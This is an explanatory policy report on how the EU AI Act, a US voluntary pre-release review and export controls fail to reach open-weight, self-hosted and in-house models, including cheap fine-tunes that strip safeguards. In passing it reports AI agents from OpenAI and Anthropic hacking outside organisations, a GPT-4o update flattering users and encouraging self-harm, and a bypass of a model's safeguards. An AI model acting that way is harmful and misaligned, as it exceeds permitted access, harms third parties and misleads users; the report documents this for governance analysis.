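# Why institutional AI governance frameworks fail to reach open-weight and privately deployed models

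## What open-weight and private models are, and what governance frameworks assume

Most rules on artificial intelligence place duties on organisations. The company that builds an AI model, or sells access to it, has to test the model, watch for misuse, report accidents and correct faults. If it neglects these duties, someone can inspect it, fine it or at least hold it to its commitments. These rules assume that the company controls the model. However, some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download and run, and some keep models inside the company. A common claim in the policy literature is that rules written for organisations stop working for a model once people can run it unobserved.

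*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that downloadable advanced models pose risks that current governance frameworks "are not equipped to address". According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the problem begins when a model is published, after which users can copy, modify, host and redistribute it beyond its developer's visibility or influence. The most detailed account is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese company Z.ai. It reviews each stage of an existing risk-management protocol and finds that many of the measures assume a developer who can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Z.ai publishes open-weight models itself and has direct experience of this difficulty, though a developer may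 also benefit from the view that it can do little after release.

### Weights, fine-tuning and derivative models

A trained AI model is, in practical terms, a large file of numbers called weights. The model learns these weights in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can run the model with standard software and enough computing hardware. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

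An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download, usually on a hosting platform. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest such platform.

People who download a model often change it. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, usually with a tiny fraction of the original computation. A developer might fine-tune a general model to draft legal documents or work in a language it handled poorly. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Developers train some safeguards into the weights and build others, such as input and output filters, as separate software around the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk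 Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Any such change produces a derivative model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as a derivative if its maker starts with another model's weights and then trains the model further, merges it with others or quantizes it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Borrowing only the architecture or the code does not count. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. Laufer and colleagues traced five generations of derivatives of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and found 146 models, many made by outside developers. Eighteen came directly from IBM's base model, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization. The other 128 descend from two of the five fine-tuned versions.

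Press reports and companies often call all of this "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. Developers must also release the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most published models come without the full code and data information. Meta's Llama models, for instance, lack the training code and have restrictive licence terms.

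Data and code help outsiders to scrutinise a model, but the weights alone are enough to run it, alter it and pass it on, so releasing them gives up the same control whether or not the data and code are public. Only open-weight releases that fall short of the strict definition of open source can pass on licence terms that forbid particular uses, because that definition requires freedom to use the model for any purpose.

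### Four ways of running a model

How much outsiders can know or do about a model depends more on who runs it and where than on what its developer calls it. Most cases fall into one of four situations.

| Situation | Who has the weights | Who can observe the use | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Developer or cloud company | Developer or cloud company | Developer or cloud company |
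| Copy self-hosted by a company | That company, among many others | That company | That company, for its own copy only |
| Copy self-hosted by an individual | That individual, among many others | That individual | That individual, for the one copy only |
| In-house model, never released | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A hosted model stays on servers, and its users send requests over the internet through an app or an API (an interface for other software). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the customer never receives the file. The other three rows cover private deployment, which is use that outsiders cannot observe.

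Hugging Face, for example, used a self-hosted model in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion into its systems. The investigators had to feed a model large volumes of real attack commands, and the hosted models they tried first blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own infrastructure, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed within the company's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that the copy was a quantized version from the chip maker Nvidia. The arrangement didn't let Z.ai, which trained the model, or Nvidia, which compressed it, see the work, and in this case that was a benefit.

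Private hosting is also a large part of why organisations want open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists it among their advantages and adds that no provider can change or discontinue a model its users depend on. The capability gap is modest. On AISI's cyber tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months.

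An individual who downloads GLM-5.2 has the same file as Hugging Face but often a different legal position, because the EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A firm that runs a copy at work is therefore a deployer, but a person who runs the same copy at home for private purposes is not.

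Hardware limits what individuals can run. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse of the most capable models among well-resourced actors. But they also note that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

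Unlike the other kinds of model, an in-house model stays under its developer's full control, but outsiders can't see it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, and that one of them was an "internal-only research prototype" it had never meant to release. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. It could do this within days because there were no copies elsewhere. Such models are not rare. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report those employees' fears about models their companies were already running.

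### What an institutional framework needs

An institutional framework is a set of rules that takes effect through an organisation. Statutes such as the AI Act are binding and carry penalties. Codes of practice explain how to meet a statute or a shared standard. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In a voluntary government review, a developer allows a public body such as AISI to test a model, though no law requires it to. Company safety policies are commitments that a developer writes for itself. Under one such policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to take the Hugging Face incident to its internal safety committees.

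These instruments differ a great deal in force, but for any of them to bind the *use* of a model, as opposed to its release, six conditions have to hold:

1. Duty-holder: some person or organisation owes the duty.
2. Control: that party can still change, restrict or withdraw the model.
3. Transmission: the conditions of use travel with every copy and every derivative.
4. Visibility: someone other than the user can see what the user does with the model.
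5. Attribution: an investigator can trace a harm back to a party.
6. Sanction: a penalty can reach that party.

A framework can work quite well on the release of an open-weight model and hardly at all on what people then do with it. For example, a rule that a developer must test a model before publishing it needs a duty-holder and a sanction, but no control over copies afterwards. On the day of publication it normally has both, since the developer of a major open-weight model is a known company with an address. The failure of one condition can also cause others to fail. Investigators often trace harm through usage records, so poor visibility weakens attribution, and a court cannot penalise a party whom nobody has identified.

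A hosted chatbot meets all six. The company that offers it under its own name is the provider and owes the duties. The company also has control. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Transmission is hardly an issue, because no copies circulate and every request passes through the same filters under the same terms. Casper and colleagues note that a developer in this position can also check who its customers are, monitor their requests for misuse and enforce its usage policy. Its records give it visibility and let an investigator connect a harmful output to an account. As for sanction, White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) puts the maximum fine under the Act at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, and a company with offices, customers and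 revenue in Europe cannot easily escape a fine.

These conditions mean there is a party who can act and whom a regulator can press to act, but they do not make hosted models safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attackers still get past hosted models' safeguards at a high rate, and Tse and colleagues concede that providers still have a narrow view of what their customers finally do with a model.

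Someone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it until it no longer refuses anything, and upload the derivative under a pseudonym. A stranger in another country can then run it on a home computer.

The first difficulty is identifying who holds the duties. The original developer is the provider of the original model, but it did not make the modified version. Whoever changed the model is a downstream modifier, meaning someone who modifies a model that another party developed, and may or may not also count as a provider. A person who runs the modified version at home for private use is not a deployer.

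The developer of an open-weight model also loses control of it after release. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that users were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it. Hosting platforms can remove a model, which puts it out of reach of many casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can still use it.

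Transmission fails if the modifier uploads the derivative without the original licence terms, and the trained-in refusals are already gone. Filters that the developer supplied as separate software do not help either, because whoever runs the model can leave them off. There may be no visibility, since the prompts and answers never leave the machine. If the stranger then uses the model to write convincing fraudulent messages, the victim sees only the messages, and Tse and colleagues stress that the original developer cannot trace the misuse to its source. A fine set as a share of turnover has little effect on a person who has no turnover, even if an authority could identify and locate them.

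That is the worst case, in which every condition fails at once, and each step in it is a claim about law or fact that may be only partly true. A modifier may be a well-known firm. A platform may keep records of who uploaded what, and researchers are working on ways to recognise a model's descendants from their weights. A company that runs its own copy does not meet the visibility condition, but it can be as easy to find and fine as any chatbot provider, and the same is largely true of the developer of an in-house model. How often each condition fails, and for whom, is an empirical question that the general claim about frameworks tends to leave unanswered.

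Existing law still applies to open models. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, preserves the EU's other rules on consumer protection and product safety. The European Commission explains in its guidance that most AI systems in the EU have no additional duties under the Act and are subject only to existing legislation. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster wrote the messages by hand, with a hosted chatbot or with a model stripped of its safeguards at home, and a victim can sue for the loss. Enforcing such criminal and civil law doesn't require control over the model or a licence that travels with it, but someone has to find the person who did the harm, and enforcement usually begins only after the harm has happened.

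## Who owes a duty under the EU AI Act

The AI Act almost always imposes duties on a company that publishes a major open-weight model. Most people who later modify the model take on none of those duties, and someone who runs it at home for private purposes has no duties as a user. Who owes a duty depends on how the Act defines a few roles and on how much computation went into training the model.

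### Providers, deployers and private users

The Act puts its main duties on the provider, the party that places a model on the market under its own name. A provider can be a company or a private individual. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

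The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. In its view, a developer that uploads weights to a public repository places the model on the market, just as it would by selling API access or building the model into a phone app. The Commission therefore treats the developer as the provider, rather than the platform that hosts the files.

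A developer in China or California that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a European one, and must normally appoint a representative in the EU as well. It can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and owes the duties, even though it may know very little about the model's training.

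The words "commercial activity" leave some doubt about whether the Act covers hobbyists. Someone who uploads a model for free, with no business behind it, could argue that they never placed it on the market, and the Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even an unreleased model may therefore come under the Act.

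The duties of a deployer, such as a company that runs a downloaded model at work, depend on how it uses the model and are the same whether the weights are open or closed. Since August 2026, for example, deployers have had to label deepfakes and tell people when a system is analysing their emotions (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). Heavier duties will apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications and scoring loan applicants (European Commission, *AI Act*).

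The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI systems in a purely personal capacity, and Article 2(10) also exempts them from deployers' obligations. EU data-protection law has a similar exemption for households. The AI Act's exemption covers only use, so a private person who publishes a model can still be its provider. It may not cover someone who runs a model at home to make money from fraud, since that is probably not a purely personal activity. But treating the fraudster as a deployer would achieve little, because a fraudster will ignore duties such as labelling deepfakes.

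### How computation decides which models count

The provider duties discussed here apply to general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission cannot practically list every ability that would qualify, so it uses the amount of training computation as a stand-in. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one arithmetic step.

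Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. That threshold is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on a large amount of data. The criterion is only indicative, so a model below the threshold can still count if its abilities are unusually broad, and a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train does not count if it can only transcribe speech. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

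A second threshold, at 10^25 FLOP, identifies models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their possible harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can try to show that its model is less capable than the computation suggests, but it cannot contest the classification on the basis of its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to carry out the duties. That makes particular sense for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove the safeguards.

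Computation is a rough guide to risk and may be becoming a worse one. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, warned that the thresholds could quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an updated threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one.

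The threshold can also miss capable models. Developers often produce a small model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger one. They have to count the computation used to generate the training examples, unless those examples are public, but not the computation used to train the larger model. A distilled open-weight model can therefore acquire some of a leading model's abilities and still fall well below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but someone has to notice the model first.

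### What the open-source exemption lifts

The Act relieves providers of some duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it.

| Duty of the provider | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
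| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption assumes that an open release already gives outsiders much of the information that the documentation would contain. Outsiders still can't learn much from the release about the training data or how the developer respected copyright, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required. Dropping the requirement for an EU representative is harder to justify this way, because the Commission can't learn from published weights how to contact the developer, and developers with no office in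 Europe are the most likely to be difficult to reach.

A downloadable model counts as open source under the Act only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate agreement once a service passes a certain number of monthly users. It accepts narrow safety terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. The Open Source Initiative's stricter definition would exclude a model with such terms, and it also requires more disclosure than the Act does.

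The provider must not monetise the model either, and the Commission reads this broadly. A provider loses the exemption if it lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses, if users have to buy support to get access, or if the model is available only on the provider's own website and that site carries paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. A provider can sell optional services, and it can sell a premium version with extra features as long as the free model remains fully usable. Transactions between very small companies do not count as monetisation.

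Models with systemic risk get no exemption, however open the licence. The Commission doesn't explain this rule at length, but the reason is fairly clear. Publishing the weights can partly replace documentation, because outsiders can examine the model themselves, but it can't replace testing for dangerous abilities before release or reducing the risks those tests find. The provider must also keep assessing and mitigating systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission reads as including its use. An open-weight developer therefore still has this duty after giving up much of the control needed to fulfil it.

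### When a modifier becomes a provider

A recital of the Act states that people can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person who does so becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

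Many developers don't publish how much computation they used to train their models. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. This threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

A worked example shows how high these lines are. For most language models, a standard estimate of training computation is

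compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Now suppose someone fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels.

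| | Tokens processed by this model | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Fallback line, if the original computation is unknown | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| The fine-tune | 100 million | 4.2 × 10^19 |

The one-third line is 50,000 times higher than the compute used for the fine-tune, and the fallback line is about 800 times higher. Because the fallback is some 60 times lower than the one-third line for this model, a modifier's legal position can, oddly, depend on whether the original developer disclosed its training figures. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the model's parameters but can't tell from them how many tokens it was trained on.

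A modifier who exceeds the threshold takes on limited duties. Their documentation needs to cover only the modification, and their copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier owes the full set of duties, including notification.

The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Common ways of making derivatives, such as quantization and merging, need little or no training. Nearly all derivatives on a platform like Hugging Face therefore have no provider of their own under the Act, even when their maker is easy to identify.

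### Removing safeguards with very little computation

The criterion works least well for a small fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research showing that such a fine-tune costs relatively little and leaves most of the model's capabilities intact.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has systemic risk. The one-third threshold is then 10^25 FLOP, and removing the refusals might take less than a ten-thousandth of that. The modifier would fall far short of counting as a provider under the computation criterion. But the modification may well significantly change the systemic risk, which is one of the three changes that count under the Commission's underlying test, so the modifier could be a provider under that test.

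On both readings, whoever modifies the 70-billion-parameter model is not a provider, but the readings agree only because of how the Act defines systemic risk. The Act limits systemic risk to the most advanced models, and this one is below the threshold. Unless the Commission has designated it, removing its safeguards does not change systemic risk in the legal sense, even if the modified model is much more useful to a criminal.

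The Commission could treat someone who strips a more powerful model as a provider anyway, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission's guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. But its public explanations make that less likely. The Commission writes in its answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. A modifier who relied on this would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission later argued otherwise.

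The guidelines suggest that the duty could fall on the original developer. One of the Commission's reasons for treating large-scale modifiers as providers is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, and the cheap removal of safeguards is easy to foresee. A developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk would then have to consider such removal in its risk assessment before release. This would place the duty on a company that the Commission can find. For models without systemic risk, neither the developer nor the modifier has to assess the danger.

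Small modifications can weaken a model's safeguards and also make it more capable. Williams and colleagues describe a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques that improve a model after its main training. Most raised test performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If these results hold generally, a threshold of a third of the original training computation is a poor test of significant change, even on the Commission's own terms.

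The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that most people who fine-tune or adapt models could do so "without excessive regulatory burden". It also made the threshold relative to the original model. The same modification takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for people who modify large models.

There are good practical reasons for this choice. Williams and colleagues estimate that there are at least thousands of downstream developers. They report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows customers to modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Making all downstream developers providers would create a very large number of duty-holders, nearly all of them harmless. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a downstream developer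 had caused concrete harm. Such harm may be rare, but it is also difficult to prove that a modification caused it.

Their own proposal would impose duties on downstream modifiers only if a modification has raised risk to an unacceptable level, or is sufficiently likely to have done so, and only if regulating the modifier as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. Legislators could combine a specific test, such as a threshold for computation, with a general one that covers anyone with reason to believe that their changes are dangerous. The general test would cover a person who deliberately removes safeguards, however little computation they use. The duties could also be lighter than a provider's and be written as broad principles rather than detailed requirements.

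Williams and colleagues expect that governments will also need to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. A company can do that if it offers fine-tuning on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights. Another option is to leave the Act unchanged, clarify how liability law applies to modifiers and issue voluntary guidance. Lighter downstream duties would mainly affect companies and researchers who publish under their own names. They would also apply to someone who uploads a model with its safeguards removed under a pseudonym, but the Commission would have to identify that person before it could enforce them.

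### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them, through its AI Office, only since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents and information. It can then evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Finally, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

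The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies if the provider ignores a request for information or refuses access to a model. The Act's 7% maximum is for prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Christoph estimates that 3% would still be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The office is small for this work. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of two units at 71, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The small staff helps explain why the office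 concentrates on a few dozen large providers. Supervising thousands of modifiers would be very hard with so few people, whatever the legal threshold.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the office's preferred tool, with formal powers reserved for cases in which discussion is not enough. Companies that have not signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can expect less trust and more questions from the Commission than those that have. As of May 2026, the most prominent company outside the code was Meta, which develops the Llama open-weight models.

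The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies worldwide received requests, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In September a Commission spokesperson publicly warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this warning was new in connection with specific incidents.

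The most advanced cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. OpenAI also publishes open-weight models, but the investigation concerns agents it was running itself.

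No public report up to early December 2026 identifies an open-weight model as the subject of an investigation or fine under the Act. That is weak evidence about the Commission's intentions, since it has had the powers for only four months. It also did not name the companies that received its first requests, and open-weight providers may well be among them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the news site Euractiv asked Meta and the French company Mistral, which both publish open-weight models, whether they had received requests. Neither had replied by the time of publication. Nobody has yet seen how the Commission would use its stronger powers against an open-weight provider, or what a recall would mean for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

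Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain the model if they can't do so or if recovering information about its training data would be a disproportionate burden. The delay matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a company usually retires a hosted model after a few years, but people can keep using and modifying old weights for as long as they like. Someone who publishes a modest fine-tune of an older model today does not become a new provider with an earlier deadline.

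Enforcement against deployers is further behind because it depends mainly on national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025, as 高 reports from a European Parliament briefing. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, but postponed the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a company that uses its own copy of an open-weight model to rank job applicants will have none of the Act's high-risk duties, even though the company is easy to identify.

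## Who owes a duty in the United States

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. The federal government has asked developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary review, and in June 2026 it used export controls to stop access to two of them. California and New York have passed their own laws. A company that hosts a very powerful model has to consider all of these measures, while a company that publishes the weights of an equally powerful model mainly has to consider the state laws. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model normally has no duties under any of them.

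### The voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns cybersecurity. It directs agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 3, on the release of new models, is the part that matters for developers.

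*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and they can help officials choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release that press reports usually give as the endpoint.

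The order creates no legal duty to do any of this. Section 3 lists what developers "would be able to" do, and it may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) agrees that the order formally imposes no obligations on developers, but questions whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates". Strictly speaking, the duty-holder condition therefore fails for every developer, including those whose models are hosted.

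Developers still face real pressure. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, outlined a limited rollout in a memo. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That overstates the law, but the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, so a company would be unwise to treat such a request as optional.

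The administration has kept the framework secret, so outsiders can't check what participating companies have agreed to. Officials went through it on 4 August with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get access, without legislation authorising this.

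The lawsuit has so far produced an index of the government's records but none of the records themselves. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, mostly on grounds of national security and commercial confidentiality. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI laboratories which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already approving partners before they had finished the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached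 in September.

The secrecy makes it hard to tell whom the framework covers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the August meetings, reported that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" capability or a national security risk, and that companies without an invitation did not know its contents. More than two months later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

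### How the review came to leave out open-weight models

Executive Order 14409 does not mention open weights. The unpublished framework excludes them by defining a covered frontier model as closed-source, according to Axios. The framework also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them.

Under the framework, the developer of a covered model would apparently limit its own employees' access to the model during the 30 days, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. An open-weight developer could do all of this too, since its model is on its own servers until release.

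The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons. Anyone can download open weights and remove the safeguards, which would make a safety review fairly ineffective, and excluding open models might encourage American companies to build more of them to compete with Chinese ones. The first reason applies to a review of safeguards, but the order calls for a test of cyber capabilities, which testers can measure with the safeguards switched off.

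The second reason fits what officials have said in public. According to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office helped design the review, the administration wanted American open models to become a top choice around the world (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, August 2026). There was also industry interest. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before officials presented the framework (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026), though nothing public shows that he asked for the exclusion.

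Mitchell reported that officials told industry on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. About a week later, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管* (2026), WIRED reported that a White House official expected the framework to include open models within the coming months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials worried that if only closed models could earn government approval, businesses might avoid open ones, and American companies would have less reason to build them. But they also recognised that a test lasting up to 30 days could slow development.

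No extension had been publicly announced by early December 2026. The October index lists only the July text of the framework, but this is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because Protect Democracy had asked for the version finished by 1 August and the administration could have revised it privately since then. The capability condition may also be close to being met. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tests holds, the best open-weight models would match GPT-5.6 between late October 2026 and late January 2027.

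An extension would still do little about many of the strongest open-weight models, which come from China. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, naming models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The framework depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and a laboratory in Beijing has much less use for it.

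### The June 2026 export directive

Export control let the government issue a binding order to a named company, which it could not do through the voluntary review. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Access returned on 1 July.

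The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

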